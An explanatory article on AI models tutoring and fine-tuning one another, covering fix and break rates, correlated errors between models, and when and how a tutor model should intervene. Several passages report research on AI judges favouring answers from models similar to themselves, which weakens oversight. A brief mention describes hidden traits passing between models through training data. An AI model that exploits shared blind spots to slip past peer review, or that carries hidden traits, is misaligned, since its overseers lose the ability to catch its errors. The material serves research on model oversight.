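# Multi-agent peer tutoring: AI systems that correct and fine-tune one another

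## What it means for AI systems to tutor one another

In multi-agent peer tutoring, AI models correct or train one another, either in place of correction by people or alongside it. Most of these models are language models, which are neural networks that take in a text, called the prompt, and continue it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. What a network has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how likely each next token is. The tutor is the model that gives feedback, data or training to another model, the student. The tutor does not have to be the stronger model, and the two may swap roles.

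*Be My Tutor* (Byeon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) paired two versions of Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion weights, one stronger in physics and the other in chemistry. The physics model, acting as the student, was given a question about heat capacity. It counted the ways a molecule can move (translation, rotation, vibration), treated each vibrational one as if it contributed like the rest, and got the wrong answer. The chemistry model was given the question and the attempt, and wrote a critique telling the student to isolate the vibrational part from the measured heat capacity and not to count it like translation or rotation. The critique didn't include the answer. On its second attempt, the student subtracted the translational and rotational contributions from the measured value, took the remainder as the vibrational contribution, and got the question right. It's a little surprising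 that the mistake was in the student's own stronger subject, but Byeon and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such corrections happen.

At this point the student's weights have not changed. If someone clears the prompt and asks the question again, the student may well repeat its mistake, because the critique was only in the prompt. This is called correction in context. Byeon and colleagues also used such feedback for training. They let the student answer from the question alone, and at each token of that answer they computed its probabilities for the next token twice, once with only the question in the prompt and once with the critique added (plus a correct answer of the student's own, if it had found one). They then adjusted the weights to move the probabilities without the critique towards those with it. After enough such steps, the student answers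 more nearly as if it had read a critique, even though the prompt contains none. This is called correction in weights, and it persists after the prompt is cleared, along with any errors the student learned from the critique.

Fine-tuning changes the weights of an already trained model. In the simplest version, the model is trained to give example answers a high probability. Adjusting every weight takes a lot of computing resources, so researchers often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Where a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the add-on has rank 8, B and A together hold 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Byeon and colleagues used LoRA to make their specialists from a single original model.

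Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model generates several answers of its own, called rollouts, a checker or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs or, more informatively, the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The physics model above was trained by distillation, and its teacher was the same model with a critique in its context. Training data can also carry traits that the text never mentions, which is called subliminal learning. An agent is a language model in a loop with tools. It can run code, read and write files, and message other agents, so it can start a fine-tuning run on another model.

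The idea that learners can teach each other is older than language models. In 1998, Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell proposed co-training for data in which every example has two separate descriptions, such as the words on a web page and the words in the links that point to it. Two classifiers each learn from one description, starting with a few labelled examples, and each adds the cases it classifies most confidently to a shared training set. *Deep Mutual Learning* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2017) doesn't need separate descriptions. It trains two image classifiers side by side from different random starting weights. Each network's loss combines its error on the true labels with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its peer's class probabilities and its own, which measures how much they differ. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the accuracy of a network with 3.3 million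 weights rose from 73.65% to 77.39% when it learned beside one eleven times its size, and the larger network's accuracy rose from 78.69% to 80.28%. Zhang and colleagues credit the true labels with keeping the two networks from drifting into agreement on wrong answers, but a language model's critique has no such check unless someone supplies one.

### Who teaches whom

In the most familiar arrangement, a strong model teaches a weak one. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, tested a simple version of this in context with two open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral. Alone, Llama solved 83.8% of 500 arithmetic problems and Mistral solved 34.6%. Each then solved the problems again with the other's worked solution in its prompt. Mistral's score rose to 85.2%, slightly above what Llama had scored alone.

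Teaching in the other direction, from weak to strong, did harm in Reitich's experiment, where Llama's score fell to 67.4% when it was shown Mistral's solutions. Reitich asked neither model to check the solution it received, so a proper critique might do less harm. A weaker tutor can also help. The larger of Zhang and colleagues' networks gained from a smaller peer, though this was during training and with the true labels available.

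Models of roughly equal ability can teach each other, as Byeon and colleagues' specialist models did. The two models swap roles within every round, and each then gives feedback using what it has just learned. Both models improved in both subjects in all three pairings they tried: physics with chemistry, chemistry with materials science, and materials science with physics.

A single model can also be both tutor and student. In *Enhancing LLM Problem Solving via Tutor-Student Multi-Agent Interaction*, Özdemir and Oztop (2026) gave one coding model with seven billion weights two prompts. Under the student prompt, it writes a program. Under the tutor prompt, it lists the program's faults without seeing a reference solution, then gives a verdict. The exchange stops when the verdict is "correct". The hope is that a model, like a person, finds mistakes more easily when reviewing code than when writing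 it. On 100 programming problems, two rounds raised the average share of test cases passed by 0.83 percentage points over the first attempt, to 31.62%, with a spread of 2.29 points across runs. The gain is small, and a tutor with the same weights as the student is likely to miss many of the same mistakes.

In the remaining arrangement an agent runs another model's training. It chooses or writes the data, launches the fine-tuning job, reads the results and tries again, and it may never comment on a single answer. (An older practice in reinforcement learning, action advising, has the tutor recommend the student's next move instead.)

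### Fixes and breaks

Feedback can mend a wrong answer, and it can spoil a right one. Let a be the student's accuracy before feedback. Let f be the fix rate, the share of its wrong answers that become right, and b the break rate, the share of its right answers that become wrong. Then

accuracy after feedback = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

where a(1 − b) counts the right answers that survive and (1 − a)f the wrong ones that the feedback repairs. Take a tutor with f = 0.20 and b = 0.05. A student at 0.70 keeps 0.665, gains 0.06 and ends at 0.725. A student at 0.90 keeps 0.855, gains only 0.02 and ends at 0.875. So one tutor, with the same two rates, can help a weak student and harm a strong one, because the strong student has few errors to mend and many right answers to lose.

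Feedback raises accuracy only while the ratio of the fix rate to the break rate, f/b, exceeds a/(1 − a), or equivalently while accuracy a is below f/(f + b). For the tutor above, that limit is 0.80. Reitich points out that the fix rate must be more than three times the break rate at an accuracy of 0.75, and more than nineteen times at 0.95. At 0.95, therefore, no fix rate can make up for a break rate above about 5.3%.

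Reitich's counts for the arithmetic problems show both flows.

| Student and tutor | Accuracy alone | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, tutor Mistral | 0.838 | 32 of 81 (f = 0.40) | 114 of 419 (b = 0.27) | 0.674 |
| Mistral, tutor Llama 3.2 | 0.346 | 263 of 327 (f = 0.80) | 10 of 173 (b = 0.06) | 0.852 |

Even Llama got some benefit from Mistral's solutions, which corrected two in five of its errors. But if the solutions corrected and introduced errors at the same rates for other students, they would lower the score of any student that started above roughly 59%.

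Accuracy can also fall when the break rate is low. In *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), models reconsidered their own answers to grade-school word problems. Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%, even though it broke 8.3% of its right answers. GPT-4 Turbo broke only 3.2%, but its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. Both models are old, but it is still true that accuracy falls whenever a model breaks more right answers than it fixes wrong ones.

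Further rounds do not restore the strong student's accuracy. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if both rates stay constant, accuracy approaches f/(f + b) from any starting point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − b − f. With the tutor in the worked example, that factor is 0.75 and both students approach 0.80. The weak student rises from 0.70 to 0.725 and then 0.744, while the strong one falls from 0.90 to 0.875 and then 0.856. The predicted curves closely matched five rounds of self-correction across several models and benchmarks, but those experiments did not test whether the predictions hold for a separate tutor.

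The formula holds exactly on any set of questions scored before and after tutoring, but the rates may not carry over to a new student or a new prompt. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's, and proposes that strong models mostly err in the set-up and logic of a problem, where errors are harder to fix. If that is right, we should expect the fix rate to fall as students improve, and the worked example makes tutoring the strong student look more effective than it is. The break rate can also change with the prompt. When Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, it broke 28 of them; with helper material from Mistral in the prompt, it broke 100.

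### Why a gain needs an equal-cost baseline

A tutored answer takes at least three generations: an attempt, a critique and a revision. The student could instead use those tokens to think for longer alone, or to answer several times and take the most common answer (self-consistency). Tutoring therefore helps only if it beats the same models working alone with the same number of tokens or the same compute.

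The measured benefit of peer tutoring can depend heavily on the baseline. In Byeon and colleagues' physics–chemistry pair, the physics model's chemistry score rose from 37.3 to 58.9 with its peer's feedback, a gain of 21.6 points. The same model reached 56.7 when it trained for the same number of steps on the same questions, guided only by its own correct answers. The peer's feedback therefore added 2.2 points and made each step about 7% slower.

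The evidence on models that confer in context is mostly unfavourable. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that, with equal budgets of thinking tokens, single agents matched or beat teams across three model families on questions that require several linked steps. In one comparison from *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), models that revised alone scored 65.3% and models that debated scored 62.0%. *PACE* (2026) gathers budget-matched comparisons, and two multi-agent designs trailed single agents by an average of 4.2 points across 18 comparisons on software and terminal tasks, each with only 20 instances. In another set of results that it reanalyses, multi-agent systems beat a single reasoned answer in 42% of comparisons but beat self-consistency in only 25%, though the single-agent figures there are the best of several, which biases the comparison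 against the teams. In one exception, at comparable compute, debate beat self-consistency by 1.3 points, and a mixture of agents, which combines several models' answers, beat it by 2.7.

The multi-hop study gives a theoretical reason for the general pattern. A message that one agent writes about a text cannot hold more information about the answer than the text did, so dividing the work risks losing information. This argument is strongest when all the agents share the same weights. A chemistry specialist may bring knowledge that is in neither the question nor the student, and we can learn rather little about that case from debates among copies of one model.

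### Teaching-like text, changed behaviour and lasting skill

An AI student that thanks its tutor and promises to check its units next time may have done nothing more than produce text. In *When AI Agents Teach Each Other*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) study Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They distinguish discourse that resembles peer learning from changed behaviour, such as saving a note for later use, and from actually acquiring a skill. Nearly all their evidence is discourse, and they make no claim about skill.

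Changes in a system's answers are easy to observe, but they don't by themselves show that it has learned, because the new answers may be worse. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compared the labels of a debating panel with those of a single reference model on tasks that involve judging whether a source supports a text. When the two disagreed, the panel was right 54.3% of the time on one dataset, 50.2% on another and 29.6% on a third.

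To test whether a student has gained a lasting skill, an evaluator removes the tutor, clears the prompt and sets new questions of the same kind. Correction in context will show no effect on this test, because clearing the prompt removes it. A note that an agent rereads before each task lasts longer, but only helps while the agent keeps reading it. Correction in weights can pass the test. The questions must be new, since the student may have memorised the old ones, and the test must also cover what the student could do before, since training on one subject can erode another. Byeon and colleagues tested their students this way, each alone and in both subjects.

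## Choosing models whose mistakes differ

A tutor model can correct a student model's answer only if it has information about the question that the student lacks. It doesn't have to be able to solve the whole problem, since spotting one bad step may be enough. But if both models have learned the same wrong value for a constant, the tutor will probably mark the mistake as correct. So the choice of models comes before the design of the feedback, and the models in a good pair fail on different questions.

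### What another opinion is worth

The benefit of combining models whose mistakes differ is easiest to calculate for a majority vote, which uses only the models' answers. Suppose three models each get 70% of questions right, so the majority is right when at least two of them are. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If all three always get the same questions wrong, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and the second and third models add cost without improving accuracy.

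Real models fall somewhere in between. To find out where, score each model 1 on every question it gets wrong and 0 on every question it gets right, and let r be the correlation between two models' scores, averaged over all pairs. If each model errs with probability p, the share of N models that err on a question has variance p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)r)/N. For n independent models it would be p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent voters:

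n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Three models whose errors have a correlation of r = 0.8 are equivalent to 3/2.6, or about 1.15, independent models. Adding more models of the same kind soon stops helping, because the equivalent number of independent models can never exceed 1/r. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of r = 0.1, where a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

The accuracy of a vote depends on how the errors cluster as well as on the effective number. In one simple case, the three models give a common answer on a random 80% of questions and answer independently on the rest. Here r is 0.8 and the majority is right 71.7% of the time, 1.7 points better than one model alone. The correlation also does not reflect whether two wrong answers are the same. This matters for tutoring because identical wrong answers look like confirmation, whereas a disagreement at least shows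 that there is a mistake.

### How alike current models are

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The rate was 42% for 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, compared with 13% if models chose randomly among the wrong options. For 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, it was 60%, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even when different companies had made them. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced link between them.

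Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement) for multiple-choice questions. For each question, they multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. This gives the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Averaged over all questions, it is the observed agreement, c_obs. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. Then

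CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

If two models each give the correct answer an average probability of 0.7 on four-option questions, the agreement expected from independent models, c_exp, is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. An observed agreement of 0.76 would then give a CAPA of 0.5, halfway between independence and complete agreement. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that CAPA rose with accuracy.

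Those models are old, but newer ones look no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth 1.41 independent judges. In *FinGREAT* (2026), a test on financial text, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were equally accurate in classifying 483 passages. Together they misclassified 43 passages, 27 of which both got wrong. Each therefore made 35 errors, and two independent models with that many errors would share two or three. Some of the overlap may come from ambiguous passages, which *FinGREAT* does not separate from real mistakes.

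Three papers examine how overlapping mistakes affect a vote among larger panels of models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) reanalysed seven models' answers to 555 four-option questions, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models.

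| Panel | Effective voters | Best single model | Vote | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, 9 models | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.9% |
| Nee and colleagues, 7 models | 2.58 | 95.3% | 88.6% | 99.8% |
| Colombian law, 15 models | not reported | 90.5% | 84.3% | 98.4% |

At least one model in the panel nearly always had the right answer, yet voting did no better than the best model, or did clearly worse. On the Colombian questions, the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so a wrong answer often attracted several votes. Weak models also help explain the result, since the panel in *Wavering Oracles* included models with accuracies as low as 63%.

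### What similarity costs a tutor

A tutor that closely resembles its student will tend to pass answers that need correcting, because models often accept mistakes they would make themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers as right or wrong without a reference solution. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small sibling Qwen2.5-7B as right, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, where the true answers were known, Llama scored 51% and the small Qwen 41%. Across the nine judges, the correlation between the scores a judge gave models and their similarity to it averaged 0.84. This is partly because more accurate models are also more similar to the judges, but with accuracy held constant the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65.

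Similarity also limits what a student gains from training. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned large models (seven to nine billion weights) on labels written by small ones (one to three billion), a set-up known as weak-to-strong generalisation. The large models started at an average accuracy of 75.1%, which was 4.1 points below the small models, which had already been trained on each task. The large models then gained 7.4 points and overtook their teachers. They gained more on tasks where the two models' errors were less alike, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. The correlation fell to −0.35 once Goel and colleagues allowed for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student, so a good part of the pattern reflects how far ahead the teacher was.

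They also estimated how much the small models could teach the large ones beyond drawing out what the large ones already knew. Training the large models on the true labels raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Adding the questions that only the small model got right raised the estimated ceiling on that gain to 14.1 points. Large models trained on the small models' labels answered 42% of those extra questions correctly, so they did learn some of what only the small models knew. All of this evidence is correlational. A causal test would need to make a model less similar to the one it teaches while keeping its ability the same, and nobody has done that yet.

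### Copies, siblings and models from other developers

Using copies of one model needs the fewest resources, because a single set of weights can play every role. The copies can catch slips that occur in only some attempts, but they share whatever the model has learned wrongly. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 among repeated samples from one model. Even at 0.53, no number of samples is worth more than 1.9 independent ones. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 models approve or reject claims, solutions and programs. They estimated the correlation between the underlying judgements, which is usually higher than r. Its median was 1.00 for repeated samples of one model, and it averaged about 0.6 for open models from different families.

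When siblings are fine-tuned on different fields, like Byeon and colleagues' physics and chemistry models, their developer knows what each was trained on and can expect each to help in its own field. Outside those fields, both depend on the same base model, so they will probably have the same gaps. A shared base can also let hidden traits pass from one to the other through training data. The siblings need different fine-tuning data, because changing only the random seed does little. Hossain and colleagues trained two Qwen judges that differed only in their seed, and adding the second to a panel raised the panel's effective size by 0.11. If a panel includes several siblings alongside unrelated models, it is better to give the whole family one vote, as *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes for models that read images, because five siblings with r = 0.9 are worth only 1.09 independent votes.

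Using models from other developers is the obvious way to get different mistakes, and it usually works better than using copies of one model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on order-of-magnitude estimates and found that thirty estimates from one model were equivalent to 1.1 to 1.3 independent ones, while thirty from different models were equivalent to 1.65. That is a modest improvement for the trouble of running many models. The developer's name is also a poor guide to which model to pick. Kohli's most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in Hossain and colleagues' tests frontier judges from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as three Gemini models were with one another (0.40). *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that an auditor from another family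 shared no fewer errors with the judge than one from the same family. The measured overlap in errors did seem to matter. Replacing the judge's verdicts with those of a second stage gained 10.0 points where their errors overlapped least and 3.0 where they overlapped most, though only six set-ups support this.

Models' errors overlap less when the models differ in ability than when they come from different makers. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier judges and those of small open ones. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones doubled the panel's effective size, from 1.88 to 3.83. But the small judges were right only 66% of the time, and the mixed panel's vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote among only GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second, harder set of safety questions, where the frontier models had little advantage,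 the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

### When the peer is wrong

A weak peer with unusual knowledge is useful only if the student can tell its good advice from its bad. Nee and colleagues measured this by having a simulated user suggest an option after the model had answered. GPT-4o accepted 79.9% of correct suggestions when its first answer was wrong, and 8.3% of wrong suggestions when its first answer was right. Mistral 7B accepted 75.6% of the correct suggestions, but also 62.2% of the wrong ones. SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, accepted every suggestion, right or wrong.

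We can combine these rates with the overlap between two models. Let U be the rate at which the student accepts a correct suggestion and F the rate at which it yields to a wrong one. If the peer simply states its answer, and the student changes its own only when the two differ, then

change in accuracy = U × (share only the peer gets right) − F × (share only the student gets right)

The fix rate thus depends on whether the peer has the right answer and whether the student accepts it. The formula leaves out cases where a wrong suggestion still prompts a useful rethink. It may also overrate weak peers, because the wrong suggestions in Nee and colleagues' study came without an argument, and a wrong solution with its steps shown could be more persuasive.

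### A procedure for choosing

A developer can test each candidate alone on the same held-out questions, which should have known answers and resemble those the system will face. The models should not see one another's answers, because discussion makes them err together. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Convinced Whom?* that after twelve rounds of debate, three copies of a model were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for copies that reflected separately. For each candidate, the developer can then count the questions that both it and the student get right, that only one gets right, and that both get wrong. The share of questions that at least one of them gets right is the highest accuracy the system could reach by choosing between their answers.

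Here is an invented example with 100 questions and a student that gets 70 right.

| Candidate | Right alone | Both right | Only student right | Only candidate right | Both wrong | r | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: second run of the student | 70 | 67 | 3 | 3 | 27 | 0.86 | 73% |
| B: equally able, other developer | 72 | 60 | 10 | 12 | 18 | 0.47 | 82% |
| C: weaker specialist | 55 | 40 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 0.07 | 85% |

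C has the highest ceiling, but whether it is the best tutor depends on the student. With GPT-4o's rates of accepting good and bad advice, the formula predicts a gain of 9.5 points from C and 8.8 from B. With Mistral 7B's rates, it predicts a gain of 2.9 points from B and a loss of 7.3 from C. If most of C's fifteen questions are in one subject, the simplest remedy is to use C only for that subject, which is the idea behind the competence gates in some training methods.

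The table includes a second run of the student because any model gains a little from a second attempt, so a peer's ceiling should be well above 73%. Guessing also inflates the ceiling. On four-option questions, a candidate that knew nothing would still guess correctly on about a quarter of the 30 questions the student missed, raising the ceiling to 77.5%. Asking for free-text answers, or counting only questions that a candidate gets right on repeated runs, removes most of this inflation.

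Candidates should also have the same token budget in the test as they will have in use. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) compared four models on grade-school word problems and found that choosing perfectly among them for each question beat the best single model by 16.9 points at about 256 tokens, but by only 3.5 at 4,096. A hundred questions can serve as an illustration but are too few to base a decision on. Kohli's estimate of the effective number took around 200 questions to stabilize, and distinguishing B from C in the table would take more.

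Always choosing the best answer from a group of models sets an upper limit, and actual systems usually stay well below it. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Donghwan Kim (2026) formed every group of two to four from 30 models. A perfect choice beat the best member in all 31,900 groups, but among groups of three, a majority vote did so in only 10%. Nee and colleagues got a little further by weighting each model's answer by its record on similar questions with known answers. This reached 96.2%, 0.9 points above their best single model and 3.6 below the limit.

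## Writing a correction that fits the student's work

A well-chosen tutor has information that its student lacks, but that information helps only if the tutor puts it into a correction the student can use. The developer has to decide when the tutor intervenes, which parts of the student's work it receives, and what it writes. These choices affect both the fix rate and the break rate, since a badly timed correction can cause the student to change a right answer to a wrong one.

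### When to speak

Researchers in reinforcement learning studied the timing of advice well before language models could write useful critiques. In action advising, a tutor watches a student learn a game and sometimes recommends a move. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, gave the tutor a fixed number of recommendations and compared four ways of spending them. The tutor had already learned the game, so for each situation s and move a it had an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that would follow. Torrey and Taylor measured the importance of a situation as the gap between its best and worst moves:

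I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

I(s) is close to zero when every direction open to Pac-Man is worth about 2,000 points, so advice would achieve little. If one direction leads into a ghost and is worth only 1,600, I(s) is 400 and advice may save the game.

The simplest method, early advising, uses the whole budget on the first situations the student encounters. Importance advising gives advice only when I(s) passes a threshold. Mistake correcting keeps that threshold, but the student also announces its move, and the tutor gives advice only if it would have chosen a different one. Predictive advising needs no announcement, because the tutor trains a classifier on the student's past moves to predict the next one.

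The Pac-Man tutor could give 1,000 recommendations, about half the number of moves in one well-played game, while the student trained for hundreds of games. When both perceived the game the same way, students learned faster with importance advising than with early advising, and faster still with mistake correcting. Predictive advising also beat importance advising, with 79% to 86% of its guesses correct. In one pairing where tutor and student perceived the game differently, only 61% were correct, and predictive advising did slightly worse than importance advising. A weaker tutor, which scored about 2,600 points alone, also sped up the learning of a student capable of 3,800, but only with the two methods that aimed at the student's mistakes. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) later treated the decision to advise as its own policy, which takes into account how much advice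 is left.

A language model has no ready-made table of values for a student's next step. Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, had the teacher imitate the student instead. The teacher's prompt contained a few questions with the answers the student gave after its own explanation and after the teacher's. For each new question, the teacher then estimated, as if it were the student, the probability of the correct answer without its help (c_pre) and with it (c_post). The difference is the expected utility of explaining:

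U = c_post − c_pre

If an explanation is expected to raise the probability from 0.4 to 0.8, the question has a utility of 0.4 and ranks above one where the probability would rise from 0.90 to 0.95. The teacher explains questions in ranked order until its budget runs out.

On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each need several facts, the student scored 58% alone and 63% when the teacher explained every question. When the teacher explained only the 40% of questions with the highest expected utility, the student scored 71%. Explaining more than that lowered the score because the teacher was often wrong, and the last fifth of the explanations lowered it from 69% to 63%.

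These results depend on the teacher knowing the correct answers when it ranked the questions, and a system that already has those answers has little need for a tutor. With explanations on a fifth of the questions, the student gained up to 7 points when the teacher knew the correct answers and up to 2 when it relied on its own answers. With a much stronger teacher, which had 65 billion weights to the student's 7 billion, the student gained up to 5 points without the correct answers. When Saha and colleagues reversed the ranking, so that the teacher first explained the questions where explanations should help least, the student's accuracy fell to chance once 60% of the questions had been explained.

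The later paper *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that language models interrupt far too often when left to decide when to speak. It showed four teacher models the reasoning of a small Qwen model, 50 characters at a time, on 1,500 problems in mathematics, debugging and brain teasers. A teacher could interrupt once per problem. On average, the teachers did so in 90% of cases, after seeing 18% of the reasoning. GPT-5.2 interrupted on 98% of the problems that the student would have solved alone. Of all the interruptions, 25.5% turned a wrong answer into a right one and 5.4% did the reverse. Telling the teachers to intervene only if truly necessary made little difference.

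One remedy is to set a higher bar for speaking. In *DICE* (2026), the tutor assigns a probability to each kind of help and to staying silent, and it speaks only if

log p(best kind of help) − log p(silence) > λ

With λ = 0.69, the tutor speaks only if the best kind of help is at least about twice as probable as silence. Suppose it assigns a probability of 30% to silence and 10% to each of seven kinds of hint. The tutor stays silent because no single hint is more probable than silence. A rule that added up the hints' probabilities would have it speak, since they total 70%.

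Another remedy is to learn the rule from results. Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, had Gemini 3 Flash do the work and used a separate controller to decide when to consult the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. The controller's decision depends on the stage of the task (four options), whether the latest output shows an error (yes, no or no output yet) and whether the advisor has already been consulted, which makes 24 possible situations. It doesn't use the weaker model's own report of its confidence. In training, the controller's reward is 1 for a solved task, minus a penalty for each consultation, and it learns the average return of consulting and of not consulting in each situation.

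On 50 software-repair tasks, the weaker model solved 18% alone and the stronger one 62%. With the controller, the pair solved 48% at about half the stronger model's cost. Giving a similar amount of advice at random moments produced a worse trade-off, so the timing mattered as well as the amount. The test was small, and using the stronger model for everything is still the better choice when the highest success rate is needed.

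### What the tutor sees

Teachers who see only the start of an attempt can't know whether the student will later fix a mistake. Teo and colleagues therefore tested a second condition, in which the teacher read the whole attempt and learned whether the answer was right before deciding whether to interrupt. In this condition, teachers interrupted in 54% of all cases, but in fewer than 3% of cases where the student was right. Only 1.2% of interruptions turned a right answer into a wrong one, and the net gain per interruption rose from 20 to 30 points.

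Full information prevented many needless interruptions and most of the breaks, but it did not leave the student with more right answers overall. The gain per interruption multiplied by the share of problems with an interruption is roughly 18 points per problem for the teachers who saw part of the attempt and 16 for those who saw everything. A tutor without an answer key would not have the verdict anyway.

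For code, the tutor can see the results of running the program. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on competitive programming problems in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*. Qwen2.5-Coder solved 7.9% of the problems at the first attempt, 8.4% after reading its own critique, and 9.0% after reading the raw test results. When it saw the test results, wrote a critique and then revised its program, it solved 11.8% and broke none of its correct programs. Test results show that a program fails and on which input, and the critique helps the student work out why.

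A weak tutor may be unable to write a correction that fits the student's work. A seven-billion-parameter critic that could see test results lowered the score of a student of the same size by a third. However, these models solve so few of the problems that a handful of programs could account for the drop.

On long tasks, the tutor also has to follow the student's work as it progresses. In one software set-up from *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025), the advisor reads the student's actions and their outcomes after every five actions, then writes again. A longer interval requires fewer calls to the advisor but gives it less influence.

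### What the tutor writes

In PETITE, a method by Özdemir and Oztop, one small Qwen2.5-Coder model plays both tutor and student, with a separate conversation history for each role. The student's instructions are to answer only with code, satisfy all the constraints and update its answer after feedback. The tutor's instructions are to find every issue, including logical errors, infinite loops and edge cases. Its reply must list the program's strengths and problems, give clear instructions for improving it, and end with a decision of "Correct" or "Wrong".

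The exchange ends when the tutor marks the work "Correct". If the tutor marks it "Wrong", the review goes into both agents' histories, so the student can use it and the tutor can see what it has already asked for. The student then writes a new version, and the cycle repeats up to a set number of rounds.

Özdemir and Oztop compared this with several other methods on their 100 problems from the APPS collection. In MARS, two reviewers work in parallel and a third agent merges their comments. In Self-Refine, one model criticises and revises its own work in separate steps. They measured success as the average share of test cases passed, which is a more generous measure than the share of problems solved.

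| Method | Test cases passed | Change from first attempt | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| PETITE, one round | 31.1% ± 2.5 | +0.3 | 2,491 |
| PETITE, two rounds | 31.6% ± 2.3 | +0.8 | 5,277 |
| MARS | 30.1% ± 2.7 | −0.8 | 7,320 |
| Self-consistency, ten samples | 28.8% | −1.7 | 10,831 |
| Self-Refine, two rounds | 27.6% ± 1.9 | −2.3 | 15,286 |
| Debate | 29.0% ± 2.0 | not reported | 23,631 |

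The intervals for PETITE, MARS and debate overlap, so the test doesn't show that PETITE is more accurate. There is stronger evidence that it saves tokens. One round of PETITE used about a third as many tokens as MARS and a tenth as many as debate, because it has a single reviewer and stops early. But a first attempt with no tutor would use even fewer, and subtracting the gain shows that PETITE's first attempts already passed about 30.8% of test cases, almost the same as MARS's 30.9%. PETITE therefore reviews code with relatively few tokens, but this test gives little evidence that the review was worth having.

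The saving also depends on the tutor's decision being right. If the tutor marks a faulty program "Correct", the loop ends and the system returns that program, even if rounds remain. A tutor that passes 60% of faulty programs at the first review therefore limits the fix rate to at most 40%, even if its advice on the rest is perfect. Marking a sound program "Wrong" starts an unnecessary revision that may break the program. Özdemir and Oztop list false approval among the method's limitations and suggest a tutor based on a different model. Running the program on a few tests before accepting the verdict would be another safeguard.

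Saha and colleagues tested whether feedback works better when the tutor tailors it to the student. They filled the teacher's prompt with human explanations that had changed that student's answers from wrong to right. With the 65-billion-parameter teacher, the student scored up to 2.4 points higher than with ordinary explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The evidence is therefore stronger for choosing which questions to explain than for personalising the explanation.

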